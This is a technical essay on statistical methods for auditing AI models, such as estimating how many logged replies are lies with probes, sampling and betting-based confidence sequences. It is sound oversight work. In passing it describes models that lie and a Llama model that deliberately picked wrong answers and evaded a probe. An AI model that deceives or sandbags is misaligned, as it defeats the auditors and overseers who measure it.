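Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of draws. The best plan makes n_h proportional to N_h × S_h, so the auditor takes more items from strata that are large or varied. Cochran gives the version for strata with different costs per item, c_h:

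n_h proportional to N_h S_h / √c_h.

Suppose an SAE has 10,000 features, and the auditor wants to know what share of them make the model less honest when active. A language model has labelled the features, and the auditor uses the labels to sort the features into unlikely, possible and likely candidates. The true shares in the three groups are about 1%, 10% and 50%. For a yes-or-no measurement with true share p, the standard deviation is √[p(1 − p)], which gives about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Likely candidates take four times as much compute to test as the others, perhaps because they are active in longer transcripts. The auditor has 1,000 units of compute.

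| Stratum | Features | Standard deviation | Cost per feature | Best sample | Proportional sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 6,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 240 | 461 |
| Possible | 3,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 360 | 231 |
| Likely | 1,000 | 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 77 |
| Standard error | | | | 0.0079 | 0.0087 |

The values of N_h S_h / √c_h are 600, 900 and 250. Testing that many features from each stratum would cost 600 + 900 + 4 × 250 = 2,500 units, so the auditor multiplies each number by 0.4 to stay within the budget of 1,000. Cochran proved that this division of the budget gives the smallest possible variance, which is (Σ W_h S_h √c_h)² divided by the budget, or 0.25²/1,000. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.0079. The proportional sample takes the same fraction of every stratum. The finite population correction would lower the standard error to 0.0075 for the optimal division and 0.0083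 for the proportional sample.

The gain is modest. About 8.6% of the features have the property, and the best plan estimates this share to within 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With the same budget, the margin would be 1.7 points for the proportional plan and 2.0 for a simple random sample of about 769 features. An auditor could match the best plan's precision by increasing the proportional plan's budget by 21%.

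The auditor must also guess the standard deviations before testing anything, and a bad guess can make the rule worse than proportional sampling. Suppose the auditor trusts the labels too much and assumes that nearly all the likely candidates have the property. The auditor's guess for that group's standard deviation would then be 0.1, and the rule would give samples of 353, 529 and 29. The actual standard error would be 0.0106, which is larger than for the proportional plan and slightly larger than for a simple random sample. Neyman warned of this, and recommended proportional sampling when the researcher can't predict the variation or wants to study many characteristics at once.

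Stratification helps more when a few items dominate the total. In one of Cochran's examples, a researcher estimates the combined 1930 population of 64 large American cities from a sample of 24. The standard error is 2.4 million people for a simple random sample. It falls to 1.4 million if the researcher puts the 16 largest cities in their own group and samples the same fraction of each group, and to 1.0 million if the researcher instead samples 12 cities from each group.

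A behaviour that depends mostly on a few attention heads would resemble this example. The auditor could use attribution patching to rank the heads, then test all of the top hundred and a random sample of the other 16,028. The choice of heads would then add no sampling error within the top hundred, and the random sample would cover heads that the ranking placed too low.

### Giving some items a better chance

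An auditor can also give each item its own probability of selection, but the plain sample average is then misleading. Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling* gives the example of estimating job openings from a sample of firms. If larger firms are more likely to be sampled, the average number of openings in the sample will be too high.

Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, introduced the standard correction. If item *i* had a probability πᵢ of entering the sample and its measurement is yᵢ, the estimated total for the population is

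Σ yᵢ / πᵢ.

An item with a 1 in 20 chance of being sampled counts 20 times when it is sampled, so its average contribution over many samples equals its actual value.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 logged replies, and a lie probe gives 100 of them a high score. The auditor selects each high-scoring reply with probability 0.5 and each of the others with probability 0.05. This yields 50 high-scoring replies, of which 20 are lies, and 45 others, of which one is a lie. Lies make up 21 of the 95 sampled replies, or 22%. Dividing each count of lies by its selection probability gives a corrected estimate of 20/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 60 lies in 1,000 replies, or 6%.

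That estimate has a standard error of about 20 lies, and 90% of the estimated variance comes from the single low-scoring lie. Without that lie, the estimate would have been 40. The method is unbiased, so its errors average out over repeated samples, but a single estimate can be far off. In a Penn State example with three farms and a true total of 42, the possible estimates range from 17 to 55.

The variance is smallest when each item's selection probability is proportional to its measurement. The auditor doesn't know the measurements in advance, but can use an estimate that takes little compute, such as each component's attribution-patching score. However, a component with a large effect can have a score near zero. In the toy network, attribution patching estimated no effect for one quantity, although patching it changed the output by 9. If the auditor sampled strictly in proportion to the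 score, that quantity could never enter the sample, and the formula would give a biased total. Giving every component a minimum probability prevents this. With a minimum of 2%, the formula multiplies each sampled component's measurement by at most 50.

### Scoring everything and checking a few

A cheap score can also improve the estimate itself. Suppose the auditor has a score fᵢ for every item, and measures the true value yᵢ for a simple random sample of *n* items. The difference estimator is

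average score over the population + average of (yᵢ − fᵢ) over the sample.

The second term estimates how far off the scores are on average, so adding it corrects their bias. Survey statisticians published this method in 1976. Machine-learning researchers later developed a version for AI predictions, called prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that the two are the same for estimating an average. Researchers have begun to use the method to test AI models, as in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026).

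The correction works even for the earlier example of a probe that misses half of all lies but raises no false alarms, and so flags 5% of replies when 10% are lies. Suppose the auditor also checks 400 random replies with a method that takes much more work than the probe, and finds 20 lies that the probe missed. The average difference is 20/400, or 5%, and adding it to the probe's 5% gives a corrected estimate of 10%. The probe's error would have been non-sampling risk, but the random sample turns it into sampling risk, which the auditor can calculate and reduce. This works only if the second method is reliable.

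The required number of checks is proportional to the variance of the differences. If the standard deviation of the differences is a third of that of the original measurement, the auditor needs a ninth as many checks, so 100 checks give the same precision as 900 checks of the original measurement. The imperfect probe reduces the number of checks by less. The variance is 0.0475 for the differences and 0.09 for the true values, so the auditor needs 53% as many checks as without the probe.

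Some scores make the estimate worse. If the score were a coin flip unrelated to the truth, the differences would vary more than the truth does, and the auditor would need almost four times as many checks. A related method, the generalised regression estimator, avoids this by multiplying the scores by a coefficient, β, that the auditor calculates from the sample. A useless score gets a β near zero and has almost no influence. With the best β, the required number of checks falls by the factor 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the score and the truth:

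| Correlation between score and truth | Checks needed instead of 900 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 819 |
| 0.5 | 675 |
| 0.7 | 459 |
| 0.9 | 171 |
| 0.94 | About 100 |

A ninefold saving therefore requires a very good score. But even a weak score may be worth using if it takes almost no resources to produce. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) justifies using AI predictions in opinion research this way. It also warns that an average based only on predictions "is not trustworthy by itself".

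*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains that the difference estimator is unbiased for any scoring method, however poor, as long as the method doesn't depend on the sample. An auditor should therefore train the probe on replies outside the sample used for the correction. Otherwise the probe will probably look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

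The usual formula for the standard error also fails if the sample contains no disagreements. If the probe and the expensive check agree on all 59 replies in a sample, every difference is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. With the zero-fault calculation, the auditor can instead be 95% confident that the two disagree on less than 5% of replies, so the true share of lies is within 5 percentage points of the share the probe flags.

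### When even the cheap score costs too much

Running a probe on a million transcripts takes a million forward passes, which may be more than the auditor can run. In two-phase sampling, the auditor computes a quick score, such as the probe's, on a large random sample, then makes the measurement that needs more compute on a random part of that sample. *Two-phase random sampling* describes the method for cases where the average of the quick score over the whole population is unknown. Neyman published the theory in 1938.

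If the auditor scores *m* items and checks *n* of them, the variance of the corrected estimate is roughly

(S² − D²)/m + D²/n,

where *S* is the standard deviation of the truth and *D* that of the differences. Suppose a score takes one forward pass, a check takes 100 more, and the budget is 10,000 passes. An auditor who uses only checks can afford 100 of them, for a standard error of 0.100 × S. If *D* is a third of *S*, the best division of the budget is about 2,200 scores and 78 checks. The standard error falls to 0.043 × S, which would take almost 550 checks without the scores.

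The score may be less accurate than the auditor expected. If it were the same for every item, *D* would equal *S*, and the 78 checks would give a standard error of 0.113 × S. The auditor would have lost 13% in precision by spending compute on useless scores. This possible loss is small compared with the possible gain, at least when the score takes much less compute than the check and the auditor uses β to protect against a misleading score.

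### An AI score in a financial audit

Shekhar and colleagues combined several of these ideas for an auditor who wants to estimate the share of a company's recorded money that is misstated. Checking each transaction by hand takes considerable time. The auditor has an AI system that predicts which transactions contain errors, but nobody knows how accurate it will be at this company, even if it has worked well at others.

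Without a score, the auditor picks each transaction with probability proportional to its recorded value, as in monetary-unit sampling, but never picks the same one twice. After each check, the auditor updates a range for the misstated share, and stops once the range is narrow enough. These ranges form a confidence sequence, which remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

If the auditor knows in advance how far off the AI score can be, each transaction's chance of being selected can be proportional to its value multiplied by its predicted error. In one simulation where every score was within 10% of the true misstated fraction, this method needed fewer checks than sampling by value alone. Without a known limit on the score's error, a transaction with a tiny predicted error and a large real one could have an enormous weight, and the auditor would need a very wide range to allow for that possibility.

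When the score's accuracy is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues leave the score out of the selection and use it only to adjust the estimate. They subtract the score's expected value from its observed value and add a multiple of the difference, which averages zero, to each measurement. The multiple depends on how well the score has predicted the results so far, much as β does. They prove that the confidence sequence keeps its stated error rate whatever the score's accuracy.

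In simulations, a score that was 90% truth and 10% noise greatly reduced the number of checks. As the share of noise grew, the reduction shrank, because the method gave the score less influence. A poor score therefore meant more checks but didn't make the conclusion invalid. The main experiments used invented accounts, some with only 200 transactions, so they don't show how large the reduction would be at a real company. The proof doesn't depend on the simulations, but it assumes that a person who checks a transaction finds its true value.

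An AI auditor can use a probe, a language model's judgement or the developer's own risk score in the same way. None of these needs to be validated first if the auditor uses it only to adjust an estimate from a random sample.

### What the most suspicious items can show

For an auditor with a small budget, examining only the items with the highest suspicion scores is often the best way to find a fault if there is one, but it doesn't give a fault rate for the whole population.

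Suppose the auditor scores a million replies, reads the 100 most suspicious and finds 40 lies. The 40% rate describes only those 100 replies. The total across all million could be 40 if the score placed every lie in the top 100, or hundreds of thousands if it missed most of them. METR's first set of transcripts at OpenAI had this weakness, because OpenAI assembled it by searching for signs of intrusion.

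Finding no lies among the top 100 replies is just as hard to interpret. It would be reassuring if the score reliably ranked lies above honest replies, but the auditor would need evidence that it does so for the kind of lie in question. One of the probes that Goyal and colleagues trained did no better than guessing when Llama deliberately picked wrong answers. The top 100 replies from such a probe might contain no more lies than 100 random ones, and they wouldn't support a statistical claim.

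Shekhar and colleagues note that a financial auditor can check transactions from the largest down and stop when the rest make up, say, less than 5% of the total value. An AI auditor who ranks replies by suspicion score can't stop this way, because the scores don't limit how many low-scoring replies are lies.

The auditor can still estimate a rate by treating the suspicious replies as one stratum and sampling the rest at random. Suppose the auditor reads the 100 most suspicious replies and 300 drawn at random from the remaining 999,900, and finds 40 lies in the first group and 3 in the second. The estimated total is 40 + 999,900 × 3/300, or about 10,000 lies, with a 95% range of roughly 2,000 to 29,000. The targeted search found 40 of the 43 examples the auditor can show the developer, but almost all of the estimated total comes from the three lies in the random sample. The auditor should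 decide how many replies to read from each group before reading any, or use a method that allows for later changes.

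## Can the auditor stop early or follow a suspicion and still report valid error rates?

An auditor with a few days on site will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, and to look harder wherever something seems wrong. Ordinary sample sizes and ranges are valid only if the auditor fixed the number of tests and the method of selection in advance. Methods based on betting allow both, but they usually require a larger sample.

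### Why repeated looks raise the error rate

Suppose an auditor uses the zero-fault plan of 59 replies for a tolerable rate of 5%. One reply is faulty, so the auditor switches to the 93-reply plan, which allows one fault, and reads 34 more. After finding a second fault, the auditor switches to the 124-reply plan, which allows two. Each plan alone has at most a 5% risk of passing a model whose fault rate is exactly 5%. But this auditor passes the model if it meets any of the plans' limits, so the risk is 7.5% with two plans and 9.3% with three.

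The same thing happens to an auditor who looks for a problem and stops on finding one. In the usual test, the auditor computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and reports an effect if the p-value is below 0.05. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated trials of a reading app that did nothing. Checking the p-value after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopping the first time it fell below 0.05 produced a false effect in 37.6% of trials, compared with 5.1% for a single test at the end. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out that the error rate can reach 100% if there is no limit on the sample size.

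### Betting against a claim

Testing by betting avoids this problem. The auditor picks a claim to refute, such as "5% of replies are faulty", and starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before reading each reply, the auditor bets on whether it will be faulty, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If *m* is the claimed fault rate and *B* is 1 for a faulty reply and 0 for a clean one, each reply multiplies the capital by

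1 + λ(B − m).

The auditor chooses λ, which sets the size and direction of the bet. A negative λ is a bet on a clean reply. The auditor can change λ at any time, but only based on earlier replies. The bet can never be so large that the capital could fall below zero. If the claim is true, B − m averages zero, so the multiplier averages 1 and no strategy makes money on average.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the auditor's capital ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ if the claim is true. For a 5% risk of error, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the auditor stops betting once the capital reaches 20. The bets are fair, so the average final capital is at most 1. If the capital reached 20 in more than 5% of audits, those audits alone would push the average above 1.

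With m = 0.05 and λ = −0.8, a clean reply multiplies the capital by 1.04 and a faulty one by 0.24. An audit in which only the 21st reply is faulty would go like this:

| Replies read | Faults so far | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.19 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1 | 11.65 |
| 114 | 1 | 20.18 |

After 114 replies, the auditor can reject a fault rate of 5%. The auditor can also reject any higher rate, because these bets would lose money on average if faults were more common. The number of replies needed depends on how many faults turn up:

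| Faults found | Fixed plan | Betting with λ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 77 |
| 1 | 93 | 114 |
| 2 | 124 | 152 |

Betting takes 22% to 31% more replies in each row, but an auditor with a fixed plan has to choose the row in advance. If every reply were clean, an auditor who had planned for two faults would still have to read 122 replies to be sure of a pass, while the betting auditor could stop at 77. The largest bet the rules allow, λ = −1/0.95, reaches 20 after 59 clean replies, the same number the zero-fault plan needs, but with that bet a single fault reduces the capital to zero.

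The auditor can get a range instead of a yes-or-no answer by playing a separate game against every possible value of *m*, using the same replies. At any point in the audit, the range consists of the values against which the capital has never reached 20, and the series of these ranges is called a confidence sequence. In the game against the true value, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the range contains the true value throughout the audit with at least 95% probability.

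*RiLACS* (2021) shows how election auditors can use the same method. They draw ballots at random and confirm the reported result as soon as every value in the range supports it. An auditor with a finite list of items can also combine the range with limits known with certainty, as Shekhar and colleagues do for financial accounts. For example, an auditor who has tested 120 of the 128 heads in a layer and found no faults knows that at most 8 heads, or 6.25%, can be faulty.

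### Fairness audits and the cost of flexibility

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to audits of AI models. The auditor repeatedly bets on which of two groups will get the higher prediction, then compares the model's predictions for one person from each group. If the average prediction is the same for both groups, the auditor can't expect to gain. In tests on credit, census and insurance data, the method kept to its stated error rate. When the researchers instead repeated an ordinary test on each new batch of data, without correction, it flagged a fair model as unfair more than half the time in some cases.

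The method still works if the developer updates the model during the audit, or if the data came from a non-uniform sample with known selection probabilities. But it can take many tests when the true gap between the groups, Δ, is close to the largest acceptable gap, ε, because the number of tests grows roughly as 1/(Δ − ε)². If the largest acceptable gap is 5 percentage points, showing that a gap of 6 points is too large takes at least 25 times as many tests as showing it for a gap of 10.

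In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), many audits also ran out of queries without a conclusion when a model's gap was near the limit. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions helped little in those cases. The paper's stopping thresholds are practical choices without a proven error rate, so an auditor should not assume that every method designed for early stopping is valid.

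Even a valid method makes real effects harder to detect. In Patra and Jha's simulation of an app with a small real benefit, a test planned for 200 pupils per group detected the benefit in 52% of trials, while the betting methods had detected it in only 17% to 21% by that point. Committing to a maximum sample size recovers little of this loss. In an example with at most 50 observations, *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) lowers the threshold from 20 to about 16.7, which raises the chance of detection only modestly.

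Planning a few checks in advance is a compromise. In Patra and Jha's example, researchers check once halfway through and stop only if the p-value is below about 0.005. Otherwise they finish the study and use a threshold of about 0.048, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%. An auditor who knows how many tests the budget allows, and has no other use for the time, should fix the sample size. Betting is more useful when the answer may be obvious early and the auditor could use the remaining compute for another question.

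### Certifying a claim about internals

Asiaee uses betting to test causal claims about a model's internals, in a framework called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The auditor must first state which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each occurs. If D is the distribution of inputs and Π the distribution of interventions, the estimand is

θ = average of Y(X, I), with X drawn from D and I from Π.

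*Y* scores the result of performing intervention *I* on input *X*, from 0 to 1. It could be the recovery score from activation patching, or record whether a simplified version of the network gives the same answer as the original when both undergo matching changes.

Asiaee offers two kinds of confidence sequence. The simpler one uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the limits 0 and 1. After *n* tests, the range extends on either side of the average score by

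√[ln(2/δₙ) / (2n)], where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

The formula for δₙ divides the 5% risk among all the points at which the auditor might stop. The first test gets 3.0% and the second gets 0.76%, and the infinite series of shares adds up to 5%. The other version uses betting and gives a narrower range when the scores vary little.

Asiaee compared the Hoeffding and betting methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model should name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Each test copied the activations of a circuit's attention heads from the original prompt into an altered one. After 2,000 tests, the margin was about ±0.070 with Hoeffding and ±0.005 with betting. An ordinary Hoeffding range, which requires fixing the sample size in advance, would have had a margin of ±0.030.

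A circuit counts as certified at 0.90 when the lower end of its range reaches 0.90. These are the numbers of prompt pairs needed:

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

Betting certified the 13-head circuit at 0.90 after 102 forward passes instead of 1,875, by Asiaee's count of one pass per pair. Including the two unpatched runs for each pair, the total is 306 passes, which an auditor with little compute can still easily run. The certificate doesn't show that all 13 heads matter, since three of them recovered almost as much as all 13.

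### The same network at 98% and 56%

The choice of interventions can matter far more than the width of the range. Asiaee also compressed one layer of a small network that reads handwritten digits from 512 units to 256. Each test swapped the values of some retained units for the values they would have had on a different image, in both the original and the compressed network. With one compression method, the two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. At the 10% chance, betting certified 90% agreement after 93 tests. At the 50% chance, none of the compressed networks came close to 90% agreement.

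Both figures are correct for the population they describe. But a developer who preferred the higher one could choose mild interventions, and a narrow range would not reveal this. The auditor should fix the distribution of interventions before testing, and ideally report results for several distributions. The result also depends on how agreement is scored. Under severe swaps, agreement for one compressed network was 0.67 when the score counted only whether the answers matched, and 0.58 when it compared the networks' output probabilities.

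Betting needed 64 tests to reach 90% even for an exact copy of the network, which never disagrees with the original. This is because Asiaee limits λ to between −½ and ½, so each agreement multiplies the capital by at most 1.05, and the capital needs at least 62 agreements to reach 20. A fixed zero-fault plan would need only 29 tests.

### Following a suspicion

After a few failures of a similar kind, an auditor will want to test more cases like them. A plain average would then exaggerate the failure rate. Asiaee's solution is to draw each intervention from a mixture,

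q = (1 − α)Π + α × (the auditor's own choice),

and multiply its score by the weight Π/q, a version of Horvitz–Thompson weighting. The auditor can revise the choice after every result, but has to make it before seeing the next one. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), because every intervention keeps at least a share 1 − α of its original probability. With α = 0.3, the largest weight is 1.43.

The same method works for inputs. Suppose 2% of prompts concern hacking, half of the replies to them are faulty, and all other replies are fine. The overall fault rate is 1%, so an auditor who samples at random finds the first fault after 100 replies on average. If the auditor instead directs 30% of the draws at hacking prompts and makes the rest at random, the first fault appears after about six. Each hacking prompt then gets a weight of 0.064, so the weighted fault rate is still 1% on average.

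In Asiaee's experiments, directed sampling usually slowed the audit down. Certifying one compressed network at 90% took 131 tests with it and 64 without. This is partly because the method divides the weighted scores by the largest possible weight to keep them below 1, which makes each winning bet smaller. In another experiment, the auditor tried to prove that a poor compressed network agreed with the original less than 70% of the time. This took a median of 88 tests with plain sampling, 118 when the auditor learned from earlier failures, and 201 when the auditor followed a fixed guess.

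Asiaee concludes that directed sampling is better suited to finding failures than to certifying good results. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, since plain sampling had the lowest median even in the search for failures. But the poor network failed about 45% of the time, so failures were easy to find without directed sampling. Directed sampling should help most when failures are rare and the auditor has a good idea where they are, a case these experiments don't test.

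The error rates stayed valid when the auditor stopped early. Asiaee ran 500 audits in which the auditor checked the betting range after every 10 tests and stopped the first time it excluded a chosen value. The range contained the true value in 96.6% of the audits, above the guaranteed 95%.

The savings may not carry over to larger models. The experiments used the digit network and GPT-2 small, and all the GPT-2 prompts came from one family of sentences. Betting needed so few tests because recovery hardly varied from prompt to prompt, and it could vary much more on longer or more varied tasks. The method also clips scores to the range 0 to 1, which can hide harm. If a patch has a recovery of 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half, the true average is 0, but the clipped average is 0.5. A certificate also covers only the score the auditor chose, which may not measure the right thing.

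### When passing an audit means something

Some auditors don't want an average at all. They want to know whether there is any sizeable group of inputs on which the model does badly, and they choose each test in the light of the last. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can prove. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a share ε of all inputs and on which the model's average score is below a target *q*. The auditor then tests two opposing claims:

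- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that, by test number *m* at the latest, the auditor's strategy will have settled on groups where the model fails.

To refute the hypothesis that the model has no failure mode, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random case from it, and bets that the model will do badly. Suppose the target is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that the group's accuracy is 65%. A wrong answer multiplies the auditor's capital by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and a right answer multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. If the group's accuracy is 65%, the capital typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 25 answers. The auditor can switch groups at any time, because if no failure mode exists, a bet against any group of the required size loses money or breaks even on average.

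If the tests refute the auditor's hypothesis, the model passes. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid statistical test has more than a 5% chance of passing a model before test *m*, however good the model is, because a search that has found nothing so far may still find a failure later. From test *m* onwards, the auditor bets that the model will do well. If the auditor bets on 95% accuracy, the model needs at least 27 more answers to pass.

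The two hypotheses can't both be true, so the auditor can allow a 5% risk of error for each without exceeding 5% overall. But both can be false, because the model may have a failure mode that the auditor's strategy never finds. A pass is then a correct result about the search, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model is sound.

Zhou and colleagues show that a pass certifies the model if the auditor's strategy eventually picks only failing groups whenever a failure mode exists. Random sampling combined with a prediction model that learns where the failures are can meet this condition, as can some algorithms that balance exploring new groups against exploiting known weaknesses. However, the proof applies only as the number of tests, *m*, grows without limit, so an auditor with 250 tests can't use it to determine whether that is enough.

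Their simulation used 448 science questions and a simulated model that did badly in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failure was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who spread their tests evenly across subjects often missed it, and often passed the model. They also ran a test on real data, in which a language model had extracted social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

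The main restriction for auditors of model internals is the minimum group size, which was 5% of inputs in these experiments, so a model that misbehaves only on a rare trigger has no failure mode by this definition.

### Scanning many components

An audit of a model's internals often tests many components at once, so false alarms add up. If no attention head matters and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, testing every head would produce about seven false alarms in GPT-2 small and about 800 in Llama 3.1 405B.

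The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. With Llama's 16,128 heads and an overall risk of 5%, each test gets a risk of 0.0003%. The sample size depends on the logarithm of the risk, so it grows less than one might expect. For each component, the table gives the fixed sample size needed to estimate average recovery to within ±0.05 by Hoeffding's formula, then the sample size needed to show that the fault rate is below 5% when no faults are found.

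| Components tested | Prompt pairs for ±0.05 | Clean prompts for under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 59 |
| 144 | 1,732 | 156 |
| 16,128 | 2,676 | 248 |

Each head in Llama therefore needs about four times as many prompts as a head tested alone. In a betting test, the correction multiplies the required capital of 20 by the number of components.

Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false alarm. An auditor who only wants a list of suspect components may accept a few false alarms and instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the components reported. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/*K*, and reports the first *k* components.

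Suppose four of ten heads have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, and the other six have p-values above 0.05. The limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020. Each p-value is below its limit, so the auditor reports all four heads. With Bonferroni, the limit would be 0.005 for every head, and the auditor would report only the first two.

Patra and Jha compared these rules in simulated trials with 20 outcomes, of which three had a real effect:

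| Rule | Real effects found, of 3 | Chance of any false finding |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.43 | 58% |
| Bonferroni | 1.27 | 4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.54 | 11% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1.02 | 3% |
| e-BH | 0.43 to 0.62 | Under 1% |

The trials had 100 pupils per group. To use a correction without finding fewer real effects, they would need about 190 per group with Bonferroni and roughly 160 with Benjamini–Hochberg.

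Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or positively related. Heads tested on the same prompts may be related in other ways, since one head can compensate for another. The last two rules in the table work under any dependence, which is why they report fewer findings. The e-BH rule uses the capital from betting games in place of p-values, so an auditor can combine it with early stopping. But with 20 tests, it needs capital of at least 400 to report a single finding. Asiaee suggests replacing Bonferroni with such a rule when scanning a model's components, but has not yet tested it.

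The risk of a false finding compounds when an auditor both scans many candidates and checks the results repeatedly. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) simulated drug trials that compared several doses, none of which was good enough. A threshold meant for one final analysis led to a wrong approval in 24% of trials when it was applied after every patient from the 100th on. A rule designed for continuous monitoring led to one in 1.35%.

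Components that stand out in a scan do so partly by chance, so their measured effects tend to be too large, even after correction. The auditor should measure them again on new prompts. This also allows a design that needs much less compute, in which the auditor uses attribution patching to pick, say, ten heads and then patches only those, on fresh prompts. The correction then has to cover only ten tests. Each head needs 1,199 prompt pairs, for a total of about 12,000 patched forward passes, compared with 43 million to test every head in Llama to the same standard. The result supports claims about those ten heads but doesn't show that the other 16,118 have no effect.

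## Which errors remain however large the sample is?

Correcting for multiple tests and using fresh prompts help protect an auditor against chance findings, but not against a misleading method. Many interpretability methods can mislead, though an auditor can catch some of the resulting errors with little compute.

### Explanations of a random network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

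*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability has the same problem in a form that is harder to fix. One of its experiments compares BERT, an early language model, with copies that have random weights. A random copy has learned nothing about language, but a probe trained on its activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. The words of a review carry information about its sentiment, and some of that information remains in the activations even when the weights are random, so testing more reviews would only confirm the result.

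The proposed remedy is to compare the real model with random copies instead of with guessing. The auditor applies the same method to *B* random copies and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for a 5% risk of error.

The researchers used 100 random copies on three tasks. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the copies. The third task was to predict a place's latitude and longitude from how Pythia-160M, another small model, represents its name. The numbers that the model first assigns to each token already explained about 45% of the variation.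 Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly and clearly beat the random ones by the last layer.

An auditor can use a probe that picks up clues from the wording if the only goal is to find lies, but claiming that the model internally marks a reply as false requires showing that the activations contain more than the wording does.

Running a probe's 3,000 transcripts through 20 random copies takes 60,000 forward passes. The auditor also needs the weights, or a developer willing to make the copies. An auditor with only stored activations can instead shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which takes almost no compute. But this test is much weaker, and the random copies of BERT would probably pass it, because their activations carry information about the reviews.

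Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a similar check. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues held part of each SAE at or near its random starting values during training. The features scored 0.87 on a standard measure of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In another experiment, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so an auditor looking for a rare behaviour could miss the features involved.

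Random copies guard against finding something that isn't there. An auditor also needs a positive control, a case where the method should clearly detect something, to avoid missing a real effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured how far certain patterns in a small model's activations overlapped with patterns for moral concepts. At the token where the model settles whether to refuse a request, known moral patterns scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random patterns scored as high as 0.56. The measure could not have detected a connection between refusal and morality at that token, so a low score for refusal there would not have been evidence that the two are separate.

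### When several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error:** the result changes with the sample or the random starting point, or the analyst has skipped a correction for multiple tests.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model poorly.
- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
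- **Mismatch with the claim:** the analyst measures one thing and reports another, for example when a probe finds information in the activations and the report concludes that the model uses it.

A larger sample reduces only estimation error. An auditor can use random copies to expose many mismatches, and can detect misspecification by measuring how badly the best explanation fits. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with because the competing explanations all pass the usual tests.

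In the paper's minimal example, a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two components, A and B. The output is 1 if either component is 1. To test whether A alone explains the behaviour, the auditor sets B to 0 and checks whether the output is still right.

| Explanation | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
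| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

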